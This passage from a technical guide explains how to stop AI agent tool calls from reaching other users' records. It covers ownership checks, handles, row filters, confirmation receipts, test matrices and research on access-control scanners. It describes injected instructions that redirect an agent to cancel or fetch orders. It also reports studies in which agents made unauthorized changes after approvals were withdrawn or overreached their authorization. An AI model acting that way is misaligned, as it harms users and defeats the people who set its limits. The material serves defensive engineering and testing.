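    return conversations.create(user.id, active_order = order.id)

function get_current_order(session, chat_id):    # the tool: the model supplies nothing
    user = authenticate(session)
    chat = user.conversations.find(chat_id)
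    if chat is empty: return "not found"
    return user.orders.find(chat.active_order) or "not found"
```

Alice started from ORD-1001, so the tool returns ORD-1001. If an email contains an instruction to fetch ORD-2001, the model can't pass that ID because the tool has no argument for it. The application supplies `chat_id`, which is also a record ID, so the handler looks for it only among Alice's conversations. Storing the active order with the conversation, not with the login session, prevents two open chats from changing each other's active order. The protection disappears if a developer later adds a tool that lets the model switch the active order.

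A customer who wants to compare several orders in one chat needs some way to name them. For records with a single owner, the user-limited lookup that GitHub recommends is enough:

```
function get_order(session, order_id):
    user = authenticate(session)
    return user.orders.find(order_id) or "not found"
```

Alice gets ORD-1001 because it is one of her orders. ORD-2001 isn't hers, so the search returns the same result as it would for an order number that doesn't exist. Limiting the search to the customer's own orders is a good default because it needs no stored state and customers can keep using the numbers on their packing slips.

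A handle is a temporary name that the server gives to a record and maps back to the real ID. It suits a user who picks from a list that the server has just produced, or a record whose real ID is sensitive, such as a patient number:

```
function list_orders(session, chat):
    user = authenticate(session)
    for order in user.orders.latest(20):
        handle = random_text()
        handles.save(handle, user.id, chat.id, order.id, expires = now + 15 minutes)
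        output handle, order.date, order.items

function get_order(session, chat, handle):
    user = authenticate(session)
    entry = handles.find(handle, user.id, chat.id)
    if entry is empty or entry.expires < now: return "not found"
    return user.orders.find(entry.order_id) or "not found"
```

Alice's list contains a handle for ORD-1001 but none for ORD-2001. If the model sends "ORD-2001", the server finds no matching handle. The numbers in web lists, such as the drop-down list in *Insecure Direct Object References*, are also handles. A miscopied random handle matches nothing, but a miscopied number can match another of Alice's orders, so numbers are safer for reading orders than for cancelling them.

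CodePath, which publishes programming guides, treats handles as an addition to the access check, not a replacement for it. The last line of the code keeps that check because a bug in `list_orders` could put Bruno's order on Alice's list, and the handle would then point to it.

The remaining treatment is for records that several people may use. The handler loads the record and asks a policy whether this user may perform this action:

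```
function get_order(session, order_id):
    user = authenticate(session)
    order = db.orders.find(order_id)
    if order is empty or not may(user, "read", order): return "not found"
    return order

function may(user, action, order):
    if order.owner_id == user.id: return action in ["read", "cancel"]
    if shares.exists(order.id, user.id): return action == "read"
    if user.role == "supervisor" and user.region == order.region:
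        return action == "read"
    return false
```

Alice can read and cancel ORD-1001. She can't access ORD-2001 until Bruno shares it, and then she can read it but not cancel it. These rules are based on relationships and attributes, which OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* recommends over rules based on roles alone. Alice and Bruno both have the customer role, so role alone would give them the same access. The drawback is that the handler loads Bruno's order before checking whether Alice can access it, so a developer who logs the order or copies a field from it too early leaks data.

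### Verdict's two resolvers

Verdict, the Laravel package behind the storefront test, makes the developer state how each action finds its record. The code that finds the record is called a resolver, and Verdict has two kinds.

fissible illustrates `usingPolicyForContextTarget` with a refund. Its resolver receives the logged-in user and the order that the application has recorded for the conversation, but not the model's arguments. The function's parameter type enforces this, so a developer can't read the model's order number there even by accident. An injected instruction to refund ORD-1002 doesn't redirect the refund, although Alice owns that order too.

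An auditor should still read the code that builds this context. In fissible's example, that code receives the model's arguments and includes a comment warning the developer to use only state that the model cannot influence. If someone copied the model's `order_id` into the context, the protection would be gone, but the resolver would look the same.

With `usingPolicy`, the resolver receives the model's arguments, and the developer limits its search to the user's own orders. In fissible's storefront, Verdict therefore denies Alice's request for ORD-2001, which isn't her order, before any policy runs. A request for ORD-1002, which is hers, succeeds whether Alice or an injected instruction prompted it.

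Both kinds then apply the application's policy to the record. Verdict also logs which kind each action used, so a reviewer can find the actions whose target the model may choose and see which of them need confirmation.

### Handles compared with capabilities

Like the capabilities Hardy wanted, a handle lets a program use only what someone has given it. But a capability works for whoever holds it, whereas the handle in the code above works only for Alice, in one conversation, for 15 minutes. If Bruno copies it from a log, his session doesn't match the stored user ID, so the server finds nothing.

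That difference matters more with an agent than it did for Tymshare's compiler. Hardy's operating system kept capabilities where programs couldn't forge or copy them at will. A model's tool arguments are text, which can end up in a transcript, a saved memory or an email the agent sends. If the server drops the user ID from the lookup and accepts a handle from anyone, the handle becomes a capability that leaks as easily as any other text.

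The handle can still provide the main benefit of capabilities, narrow authority for one task. If Alice asks for help with a late parcel, the server can create a handle for ORD-1001 alone. An injected instruction then can't make the agent access ORD-1002, even though Alice could. But handles are harder to delegate than capabilities. A courier's software can use a capability directly, but to use one of Alice's handles it would have to go back through the shop and act in her session.

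### Where to put the check

A permission check inside each handler is easy to write and read, but developers may forget to include it when they write the next handler, as Grackle's developers did more than once. OWASP recommends technology that applies permission checks across a whole application, such as the middleware in Django or Laravel, so that developers don't have to add them to each method.

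For tools, the shared layer can be the function that dispatches every call:

```
tools = {
    "get_order":    { names: "order_id", table: orders, action: "read",   run: show },
    "cancel_order": { names: "order_id", table: orders, action: "cancel", run: cancel }
}

function dispatch(session, call):
    user = authenticate(session)
    tool = tools[call.name]
    if tool is empty or tool.names is not declared: return "refused"
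    record = tool.table.find(call.arguments[tool.names])
    if record is empty or not may(user, tool.action, record): return "not found"
    return tool.run(user, record)
```

If a developer adds a tool without declaring what it names, the first try is refused. The handler also receives the record instead of the ID, so it can't check one object and then act on another. Yang and colleagues found token-deletion code that did this. Verdict similarly generates a skeleton for each new action, in which every security decision raises an error until the developer fills it in.

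A handler might bypass the dispatcher by taking a second ID from inside a free-form argument and querying the database itself, or a scheduled job might bypass it by calling the order service directly. fissible lists tools outside the protected path among the things Verdict does not protect.

A row filter puts the rule in the database, which then applies it to every query on the table. In PostgreSQL it could look like this:

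```
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
    USING (owner_id = current_setting('app.user_id')::bigint);
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
ALTER TABLE orders FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

-- in the same transaction as each query, with the ID from the session:
SELECT set_config('app.user_id', '17', true);
```

Alice is user 17 here. Even `SELECT * FROM orders` now returns only her orders, so a handler with no ownership check doesn't leak other users' orders. If the application doesn't set the user ID, the query fails.

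The filter has gaps. PostgreSQL doesn't apply it to superusers or to accounts with a bypass attribute, and it exempts the table's owner unless the `FORCE` line is present. An application that sets the user ID for a whole connection instead of one transaction may leave Alice's ID in place when the connection pool gives that connection to Bruno. The filter also has no effect on copies of the data in a cache, a search index or a file store. A handler that can run arbitrary SQL could set a different user ID.

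| Where the check runs | How code gets around it |
|---|---|
| Each handler | A developer writes a new handler without it |
| Shared dispatcher | A tool or job reaches the data by another route, or takes an undeclared ID |
| Database row filter | The application uses an exempt account, a connection keeps the last user's ID, or the data sits outside the table |

Few bypasses work against both a dispatcher and a row filter, so a dispatcher with a row filter behind it is stronger than either alone. The dispatcher can express rules about actions and sharing that are awkward to write in a database, and the filter still restricts access when a developer forgets to send a route through the dispatcher.

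Wherever the check runs, it must take the requesting user's identity from the authenticated session. For a separate MCP server, that means a token the server can verify. An agent that works overnight has no live session, so the application can record the user's ID when she creates the job, in a field that no tool can write to. The handler can then look up her current rights each time the job acts.

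### Searches, bulk requests and nested records

A search has no single record to approve or refuse, so the server should first limit the search to records the user may see, then apply the model's filter. fissible's storefront includes a request for every order that contains a certain desk lamp. Alice's ORD-1002 and Bruno's ORD-2001 both contain one. The tool uses Alice's session to limit the search to her orders before it applies the lamp filter, so it returns only ORD-1002.

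The order of those steps also affects totals and page counts. If the server counts matches across the whole table and removes Bruno's rows afterwards, it may report two matching orders to Alice but show her only one. On a table of medical appointments, a count like that could reveal a diagnosis.

In a bulk request, the server must check every ID. If a tool call lists ORD-1001 and ORD-2001 for cancellation, a handler that checks only the first will also cancel Bruno's order. The simplest safe rule is to remove duplicate IDs, look up the remaining ones among the user's own orders, and refuse the whole request if the number of orders found differs from the number of IDs. Cancelling only the user's own orders would also protect Bruno, but the model may then generate a reply saying that every order was cancelled.

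Nested records need a check on the connection between parent and child. Suppose `get_item` takes an order ID and an item ID. The handler confirms that ORD-1001 belongs to Alice, then loads item 77 by its number alone, and item 77 belongs to ORD-2001. Ndebugre (2026), in *BACGUARD*, reproduced a published flaw in the project-management program Kanboard that turned on such a mismatch, between a file and the project named in the request. The fix is to look for the child only inside the parent:

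```
order = user.orders.find(order_id)
item  = order.items.find(item_id)      # not db.items.find(item_id)
```

When a tool connects two independent records, the server should check each one against the session. To refund ORD-1001 to a saved card, it should look for the order among Alice's orders and for the card among Alice's cards. Checking only that the order and card have the same owner isn't enough, because both could belong to another user, as in τ-bench.

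### What a refusal reveals

If the server returns "forbidden" for ORD-2001 and "not found" for ORD-9999, anyone can find out which orders exist. *Authorization*, a page in an application-security handbook, recommends returning "not found" when an authorization check fails, and "forbidden" only where the user needs an explanation. Alice needs an explanation when she tries to cancel the order her sister shared with her. She can already read that order, so telling her that only its owner may cancel it reveals nothing new.

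The harm in revealing that a record exists depends on the record. Alice learns nothing from finding out that ORD-2001 exists in a shop that has used every four-digit number, but finding out that a clinic has a record under her neighbour's email address tells her something about the neighbour. A create or rename tool can also reveal that a record exists when it reports that a name is already in use. A row filter won't prevent this, because PostgreSQL checks uniqueness against all rows, including those the filter hides.

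A tool's result goes into the model's input, so the model may repeat an error message in its reply. An error such as "owner is user 31, not user 17" could therefore reach Alice, even if the model paraphrases it. Verdict returns the action's name, the decision and a developer-written message, and keeps policy details and the record's contents out of the result. The real reason for a refusal belongs in the server's log. The message should still be accurate enough that the model doesn't mislead the customer. "No order with that number is available to this customer" is better than "this order does not exist", which may be false.

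### Rights that change before the action runs

A check that was correct when it ran can be out of date by the time the server acts. Alice's sister might let her change a delivery address, then withdraw the permission while the agent is still preparing the change. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* tested this situation in its main agent experiment. Agents carried out 18 tasks that made lasting changes on test services. Their system prompt allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. After the agent's first preparation step or write, the experiment withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions.

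In some runs the agent received no signal of this. In others it received a notice along with the result of its preparation, or had a tool for querying the current status. Each task had two such changes, which makes 36 runs per model under each arrangement. The table gives the runs in which the agent completed its task through an unauthorized change, on services that did not recheck the approval:

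| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some of the runs. A prompt notice worked well for the three strongest models but often came too late for Qwen, which in 12 of its 15 failures had sent the write together with the preparation step. A status tool helped only if the model used it. GPT queried it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in 12. Without a signal, the agent could not have detected some of the withdrawals whatever it read, so those failures don't show a weakness in the models.

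When the service rechecked the approval as part of the write, no unauthorized change went through. This result was certain in advance because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. A more informative result is that the recheck refused no legitimate writes in runs where nothing had changed.

A second experiment tested LangChain's human-approval feature, which pauses a tool call until a person accepts it and then runs the call without rereading the record. When the record or the approval was changed during the pause, LangChain still applied all 28 writes, while a version that rechecked before writing refused all 28. A better model would have made no difference, because the model did not run between the approval and the write.

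Moving the check to just before the write narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In tests with approvals on one service and tickets on another, a check of that kind caught earlier withdrawals and missed those that came between the check and the write. Verdict reloads the record and repeats the authorization immediately before an action runs, and fissible likewise warns that this does not replace database transactions or locking. For an order that Alice owns, a single statement can do both jobs:

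```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
WHERE id = ? AND owner_id = ? AND version = ?
```

The owner ID comes from the session, and the version is the one that Alice or a reviewer approved. If the statement changes no row, the handler refuses the request. The version condition can't replace the permission check, because revoking someone's permission doesn't change the order. If Alice's permission comes from a sharing table, the handler should read and lock her entry there in the same transaction as the write.

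If another service keeps the approvals, it can issue a reservation, which is a single-use permission for one exact change. The order service uses up the reservation when it writes that change. A reservation remains valid until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval behind it, so it should last seconds rather than hours. The study's version of this arrangement took about 47 to 57 milliseconds from start to finish. Its general-purpose checking component added less than one millisecond on average compared with a simpler check.

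Rechecking everything can also block writes unnecessarily. When approval in the study depended on a ticket's whole version, a change to a field the agent had never read blocked the write. In one test, all five models sent two approved writes together, and the first changed the version and invalidated the second. The shop could avoid much of this by tying approval only to the facts that matter for a cancellation, such as the items, the price and whether the parcel has left.

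The tasks were synthetic, each ran once per condition, and the person who ran the study also designed the guard. The numbers therefore don't measure how often rights change during a task in a working business. The argument for checking inside the write depends on the order of events, which is the same on any backend.

### Guarding an application that nobody can change

When a supplier won't fix a shop's order system, the shop can put a proxy in front of it. Ndebugre's BACGUARD is a proxy that blocks requests the application should have refused. It identifies the caller from the login token or session store, then finds the record's owner by following the database's foreign keys, the columns that link one table to another. It compares the caller with the owner. A language model handles only the cases these rules can't decide, mainly responses that contain someone else's data.

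On a deliberately vulnerable test application, 98% of attacks succeeded without protection. BACGUARD blocked every attack and no legitimate requests. A conventional web application firewall blocked 40% of attacks and 25% of legitimate requests. It looks for suspicious patterns in requests, but Alice's request for ORD-2001 looks the same as her request for ORD-1001. The 150 attacks were five scenarios repeated 30 times, so they test consistency more than coverage.

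BACGUARD also blocked the attacks on five other applications, three of them real products with published flaws, and on a seventh that Ndebugre had not used during development. In a larger test, it let through all 1,732 legitimate requests, which puts the rate of wrongful blocks below about 0.22% at 95% confidence. The traffic came from scripts, however, and real users behave less predictably. An early round of 22 probes revealed two ways past the proxy, doubled slashes in a URL and repeated parameters. After repairs, none of another 180 probes got past it.

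An operator considering it should weigh several limits:

- It needs to read the ownership data. Without a copy of the database or a service that reports each record's owner, it can't make the comparison.
- By default, its rule-based mode lets through requests to addresses it doesn't recognise. An operator can reverse this and accept some wrongful blocks.
- Where sharing rules are unclear, it abstains and leaves the decision to the application, which is the component with the flaw.
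- In a load test that sent 10% of requests to the language model, throughput fell from 232 to 42 requests a second. The typical request took 28 milliseconds, but those that went to the model took about two seconds.

Shared records are a serious problem for any outside guard. In a test with invented database designs, a rule that allowed only owners blocked three of five legitimate requests. BACGUARD's fuller version, which also reads sharing tables, blocked none. Some applications grant access through secret links that work without an account, so for snapshots in the monitoring product Grafana, BACGUARD treats the link's key as a capability and checks only that it is valid.

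In an agent backend, a proxy like this can help only if the tool handler forwards each customer's own session. If the handler calls the old order system with a service credential instead, the proxy treats the service account as the caller for both Alice and Bruno. It would then block both of them or, if the account has administrator rights, neither.

### Confirming actions on the user's own records

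An ownership check can't stop an injected instruction from cancelling ORD-1002, because Alice owns that order. Asking her to confirm first can prevent the cancellation, provided that her approval covers only cancelling that order.

Banks have dealt with the same problem for years. The EU's payment services directive requires that the payer see the amount and the payee throughout an online payment, and that the authorization be specific to those details, according to FIDO Alliance's *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020). OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* turns this into rules for developers. The server must generate the details that the user confirms, restart the process if any of them change, and check at execution that the user authorized this transaction. Each authorization works once and for a limited time.

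In the shop, the tool can prepare a cancellation but not carry it out:

```
function cancel_order(session, order_id):            # the tool
    user = authenticate(session)
    order = user.orders.find(order_id)
    if order is empty: return "not found"
    receipt = receipts.create(user.id, "cancel", order.id, order.version,
                              expires = now + 10 minutes)
    show_button(user, receipt, "Cancel " + order.id + ": " + order.items + "?")
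    return "waiting for the customer"
```

function confirm_cancel(session, receipt_id):        # the button, not a tool
    user = authenticate(session)
    in one transaction:
        r = receipts.lock(receipt_id, user.id, "cancel")
        if r is empty or r.used or r.expires < now: return "refused"
        rows = db.execute("UPDATE orders SET status = 'cancelled'
                           WHERE id = ? AND owner_id = ? AND version = ?",
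                          r.order_id, user.id, r.version)
        if rows == 0: return "refused"
        r.used = true
```

The text beside the button comes from the order because, if the model wrote it, an injected instruction could make the model describe the cancellation as a delivery update. The button sends Alice's answer straight to the server. If she typed "yes" in the chat instead, the server would have only the model's output to show what she had agreed to.

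*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* collects 17 advisories for flaws, since fixed, that let coding agents and assistants (Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code) act beyond what the user had approved. In five, the approval still applied after a relevant change. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered the action. Cursor showed users a command without some of its arguments, and OpenClaw could use an approval for one machine on another. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they don't show how common such flaws are in other products.

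Who should confirm a request depends on what needs confirming. In fissible's storefront, Alice's request to refund ORD-1001 waits for a member of staff to review the details and approve it. Submitting the approval again produces an error and no second refund. Staff can judge whether a damaged lamp deserves a refund, but only Alice can confirm that she asked for one. fissible's approval console never lets anyone approve an action that the authorization check has denied, so Bruno's order stays protected even if a reviewer clicks the wrong button.

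Asking customers to confirm every lookup would teach them to click without reading. The shop should reserve confirmation for actions that are costly or hard to undo, such as cancellations, refunds and changes of address. Verdict can also cap how often a user performs a given action. A cap of, say, three cancellations a day would limit the damage when Alice confirms something she hasn't read.

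## Testing for access to other users' records

These designs protect only the tools that use them, so a team has to test every tool by requesting records as a user who has no right to them.

The test should leave the model out. If a tester types requests into the chat, the model may refuse on one run and comply on the next, and a refusal doesn't show whether the handler would have blocked the request. A test program can build the tool call itself and send it to the handler under a real user's session. The same call on the same data then gives the same result, so a developer can reproduce a failure and confirm the fix.

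Test calls should take the same route as the model's calls. If the authorization check runs in a shared dispatcher, a test that calls the inner function directly will skip the check and report a flaw that no customer can reach.

### A matrix of 24 calls

Take a helpdesk service that several companies share. Here Alice and Bruno work for one company and Carla works for another. Each has one private ticket, and the agent has tools to read, update and delete tickets. The test program tries each tool as Alice and as Bruno on four targets: the user's own ticket, the colleague's ticket, Carla's ticket, and a number that belongs to no ticket. These are the expected results of the 24 calls:

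| User and tool | Own ticket | Colleague's ticket | Other tenant's ticket | Nonexistent ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, read | T-101: returned | T-102: not found | T-201: not found | T-999: not found |
| Alice, update | T-101: changed | T-102: not found | T-201: not found | T-999: not found |
| Alice, delete | T-101: deleted | T-102: not found | T-201: not found | T-999: not found |
| Bruno, read | T-102: returned | T-101: not found | T-201: not found | T-999: not found |
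| Bruno, update | T-102: changed | T-101: not found | T-201: not found | T-999: not found |
| Bruno, delete | T-102: deleted | T-101: not found | T-201: not found | T-999: not found |

Six calls should succeed, and the other 18 should change nothing. The team should write this table before running the test, because the correct results depend on the service's rules. If supervisors may read their staff's tickets, the table needs a supervisor as a third user, which adds 12 calls.

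Now suppose the developer forgot the ownership check in one handler:

```
function delete_ticket(session, ticket_id):
    user = authenticate(session)
    rows = db.execute("DELETE FROM tickets WHERE id = ?", ticket_id)
    if rows == 0: return "not found"
    return "deleted"
```

Twenty calls still give the expected result. These four don't:

| User and tool | Colleague's ticket | Other tenant's ticket |
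|---|---|---|
| Alice, delete | T-102: deleted | T-201: deleted |
| Bruno, delete | T-101: deleted | T-201: deleted |

The failures are all in one tool and affect both users, so the flaw is probably in that tool's handler. Grackle's neighbouring tools differed in the same way. If the query had also required the ticket to belong to the user's company, only the two calls on a colleague's ticket would have failed, and a team that tested only across tenants would have missed the flaw.

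The calls on the user's own tickets are needed too, because a handler that refuses everyone would pass all the others. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, define the two kinds of error by comparing the intended policy with what the code does. For a request *q*:

```
under-restriction = { q : policy(q) = deny  and code(q) = allow }
over-restriction  = { q : policy(q) = allow and code(q) = deny }
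```

In one study, models wrote patches for 46 real access-control flaws, and a patch counted only if it blocked the attack and left legitimate use intact. Some patches blocked the attack by denying access to everyone. With one attempt, eight models repaired about 38% of the flaws on average, and the best coding agent repaired 79%. A team that lets a model write the missing check should therefore rerun the whole test matrix afterwards.

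Each call needs fresh data. If Alice's test deletes T-102 and Bruno then tries to read it, he gets "not found" for the wrong reason. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, every test that changes data creates the records it needs and restores the original state when it ends. For the ticket tools, that looks like this:

```
for user in [alice, bruno]:
    for tool in ["read_ticket", "update_ticket", "delete_ticket"]:
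        for target in ["own", "colleague", "other tenant", "nonexistent"]:
            create_test_tickets()        # each contains a new random marker
            id       = ticket_id_for(user, target)
            before   = inspector.read_all_tickets()
            response = dispatch(user.session, make_call(tool, id))
            after    = inspector.read_all_tickets()
            compare(response, before, after, expected[user][tool][target])
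            restore_database()
```

In the test, the handler should connect to the database with its production account, because PostgreSQL ignores row filters for superusers. The `inspector` needs a separate account that can see every row. The application should keep running between Alice's calls and Bruno's, so the test has a chance of catching a reused connection that still carries Alice's ID.

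### What counts as a leak

A test confirms unauthorized access only if the response contains another user's data or the request changes another user's record. The status code is poor evidence of either. *BACFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee-management program that answered an unauthorized request with a redirect and no clear sign of success, although the request had worked. A WordPress shop plugin reported a successful update even though the ID matched no user and nothing had changed.

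BACFuzz, their testing tool for PHP applications, monitors the database queries instead. If an ID substituted by the tool appears in a query, the request has passed at least some of the application's checks. That alone doesn't prove a leak, since the corrected `get_order` also puts the requested ID in its query, along with the owner's ID. BACFuzz therefore applies further conditions. It detected 16 of 17 known flaws and 26 new ones in 20 applications.

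A team testing its own backend can get more direct evidence. For reads, Liu and colleagues place a long random marker in the victim's record and search the response for it, since the marker can't appear there by chance. Its absence is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a handler might return Bruno's email address but not the field with the marker, so each sensitive field should have its own marker. For writes, they inspect the victim's row in the database and then read the record again as the victim. The second read is useful for applications that hide deleted tickets but keep their rows.

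Search tools need a separate test because they take no record ID. The test program can put an unusual phrase in Carla's ticket, search for it as Alice, and check that neither the results nor the total includes that ticket. Carla's ticket is the best match for the phrase, so a search engine that ranks by match would put it first if nothing filtered it out. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) found that searches without an authorization filter returned another tenant's data in 98–100% of probes. They found no such leakage with a filter on the user's attributes. They tested their own open-source framework, so these figures don't show how many products omit the filter.

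Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may reveal anything in its input. On that assumption, the leak happens when `search_tickets` returns Carla's text, even if the model doesn't repeat it to Alice. The test should therefore examine the tool's result rather than the agent's reply.

A handler can also leak data through side effects. It might refuse Alice's request only after writing the title of Bruno's ticket to an activity feed or copying his text into a file she can download. After each refused call, the test program should search for the markers in everything Alice can read, including outgoing emails and her own tickets. It should also check that the refused call didn't start a job that will change Bruno's ticket later.

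The matrix also catches a handler that returns "forbidden" instead of "not found", which reveals that T-102 exists. The team should record this failure separately because it leaks no ticket text.

### How AuthProbe finds out who owns what

The matrix requires someone to create the tickets and write down who may use them. *AuthProbe* automates much of this for web APIs. It needs at least two accounts that the tester controls and the API's OpenAPI document, a machine-readable description of its endpoints. It then works as follows:

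1. It searches the document for endpoints that list records, such as `/applications`, and matching ones that return a single record, such as `/applications/{app_id}`.
2. It requests each list under every account and notes the record IDs that each account receives.
3. It fetches each listed record as its presumed owner.
4. It requests the same record under every other account whose list didn't include it.
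5. It reports a leak if the response has a success status and contains an object whose ID matches the requested one.

AuthProbe gets the IDs from the owner's list, so it can find a missing authorization check even when the IDs are random. It also tests for numeric IDs that a caller could count through, endpoints that work without a login, and responses that reveal whether a record exists.

The evaluation used two small recruitment APIs built for the test. The vulnerable one imitates the 2025 flaw in McHire, a recruitment chatbot platform, where an endpoint didn't check who could read an applicant's record. AuthProbe used two accounts with three job applications each, requested each account's applications from the other account, and read all six. It reported seven high-severity findings, six for those reads and one for a successful search through neighbouring ID numbers, and one medium-severity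 finding for the numeric IDs themselves. It found nothing on the corrected API. A scan with 50 records per account took 114 milliseconds. The results show that the method works on a known flaw, but tests on two synthetic APIs can't show how many flaws it would miss in a real product.

The match in step 5 is less reliable than a marker. A server could refuse a request with a success status and an error object that repeats the requested ID, and AuthProbe would count that as a leak. It can also miss a real leak if the response contains the victim's data but not the ID. An operator can configure a different match for such APIs.

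A more serious problem is the assumption that a user's list shows what that user may read. If the list endpoint has the same flaw and returns everyone's tickets to everyone, every ticket is on Alice's list, so step 4 has nothing to request and the scan reports no leaks between accounts. *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026) points out that a successful response can't be independent evidence of permission when the application that sent it may have the flaw. A list can also leave out tickets the user may read. If Bruno shares a ticket with Alice by a link and her list omits it, AuthProbe will report her legitimate access as a leak.

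The ticket matrix avoids this because the test program creates the records and doesn't rely on the API to identify their owners. It also covers updates and deletions, whereas AuthProbe tests only reads. AuthProbe is still useful as a quick first scan of a service whose source code isn't available, particularly if the tester compares each list with the records that the accounts are known to own.

### What code analysis finds

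A matrix covers only the tools that someone put in it. Reading the source code can reveal tools that were left out, but conventional analysers are poor at finding missing ownership checks. Widely used analysers such as CodeQL and Semgrep look for patterns that experts wrote in advance, and those patterns can't include each application's own ownership rules.

*ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to infer the rule from the application. The tool first maps every route (an address where the application accepts requests) to the code that handles it. For each route, a model generates a guarantee that the code should provide, such as that only the account that owns an invoice can read it. The model then looks for the code that enforces this guarantee and tries to describe a request that would break it.

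The researchers tested it on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source projects, half of them classified as CWE-639. They also ran each tool on the repaired code, to see whether it would go on reporting a flaw that no longer existed:

| Tool | Flaws found, of 30 | Found, and not reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 0 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 0 | 0 |
| Unstructured agent, same model | 3 | 3 |
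| ABSENTIA | 19 | 17 |

The unstructured agent could take up to 200 turns on each project but used 59 on average, usually stopping because it considered the audit finished. When the researchers had the same model examine one route at a time, it found 18 flaws, even without stating the guarantees. An auditor of an agent backend can do the same without the tool by listing every tool handler and reviewing each one separately.

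ABSENTIA produces about 77 findings per project, and many are wrong. A second model checked a sample of the findings against the code and confirmed 51%. One of the researchers then reviewed a smaller sample without seeing the model's verdicts and confirmed 42%. Results also vary between runs. When the researchers ran ABSENTIA five times on each of eight of the smaller projects, a single run found 68% of the flaws on average, but only 50% turned up in every run. A run without findings is therefore weak evidence that the code is safe.

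Models reviewing code can also mistake something that only looks like a check for a real one, and Yang and colleagues designed their tool, FLINT, to account for this weakness. They showed a model the token-deletion code whose check always passes and asked it for authorization flaws. It reported none. When they asked whether anything restricted the deletion, the model cited that check.

In FLINT, a model lists the places where an endpoint accesses stored data and proposes the checks that might protect them. A separate program then traces where the values in each proposed check came from, and only that program can accept the check. It rejected the check proposed for the token deletion.

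FLINT found 112 flaws in 44 of the 57 applications examined. In 40 of these flaws, the code had no authorization check. In 41, it checked the wrong object, and the rest had other errors, such as a check that didn't stop the request when it failed. An auditor who looked only for handlers without a check would have missed 72 of the flaws. The researchers reproduced each flaw on a local copy with two low-privilege accounts. For the flaw involving a token, they confirmed that the victim's credential stopped working, and they used control requests to confirm that a neighbouring endpoint correctly refused the same attacker.

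The researchers tested FLINT on 69 endpoints, each in a vulnerable and a repaired version. It flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, averaged over projects, while the model it uses flagged 46.7% when reading the same code directly. But FLINT also flagged 27.2% of the repaired versions. The coding agent Claude Code did better on both measures, flagging 91.9% of the vulnerable versions and 12.3% of the repaired ones. FLINT's narrower advantage is that false claims from the model are unlikely to get a flawed handler accepted. The researchers gave it 2,926 fabricated claims about checks, and none led it to accept an access known to be unprotected.

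These tools examined web applications, not agent backends, but an agent's tool handler is much the same kind of code. Each finding still needs a test. If one of them reports that `delete_ticket` lacks an ownership check, running the `delete_ticket` row of the matrix will show whether another user's ticket is deleted.

### Adding the model

Once the matrix passes, the team can test the whole agent. In an earlier test, the model might happen to refuse the request, which would hide a broken handler.

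The matrix tests whether a user is allowed to take an action, but not whether the user intended it. To test intent, the team can plant an instruction in one of Alice's tickets to delete another of her tickets, have the agent summarise her tickets, and check that none has been deleted from the test database.

An agent can also go beyond its task without being attacked. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng et al., 2026) presents 648 tasks in which an agent could stay within its authorization or take a tempting shortcut beyond it. The most common failure was collecting too much data early in the task. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run completed the task without exceeding the agent's authorization, so the overreach was usually avoidable.

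*OverAct* (2026) measures a related problem by comparing the tools an agent calls with the smallest set the request needs. If a customer asks only for her bank balance, a call that fetches her other private data counts as excess. The comparison doesn't need a second model as judge, but it depends on a literal reading of the request, and a customer might welcome some of the extra lookups.

Tests need to check what the agent sends to its tools as well as its final reply. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) runs agents against a mock backend that records the arguments each tool receives. If an agent puts private data in a ticket description or an internal note without authorization, the benchmark counts the disclosure even when the reply contains no private data. A similar backend for the helpdesk would show whether an agent had copied a protected ticket's text into another ticket, as happened in the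 ServiceNow test.

An agent can disclose sensitive information that no single record contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tests whether an agent states a sensitive conclusion that can be drawn only by combining several tool results. For example, a model could infer that an employee is ill from one ticket that mentions her long absence and another that mentions a change to her insurance. The benchmark scores task completion and disclosure separately, because an agent that does nothing would get a perfect privacy score.

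These tests measure failure rates, and a run of clean trials only limits how high the true failure rate could be. The team should repeat the tests when it changes the prompt, the model or the tool descriptions. It needs to run the matrix whenever someone changes the backend's code or database permissions.

### What to log

An auditor who investigates a real incident needs at least five fields for every tool call: the requesting user, the tool, the record ID, the authorization decision and the result. In the helpdesk, the log might contain these entries:

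| Requesting user | Tool | Record ID | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | `read_ticket` | T-101 | Allowed, owner | Returned |
| Alice | `delete_ticket` | T-102 | Denied, not owner | No change |
| Alice | `delete_ticket` | T-999 | Denied, no such ticket | No change |
| Bruno | `delete_ticket` | T-201 | None recorded | Deleted |

If the log records the service account instead of the session's user, every entry shows the same account. If a handler replaces the requested ID, as Grackle's repaired tools do, the log should contain both IDs. For a search, it should list the IDs of the records returned. A vague event name is little help. Yang and colleagues report that the business-intelligence platform recorded the token deletion under a generic event.

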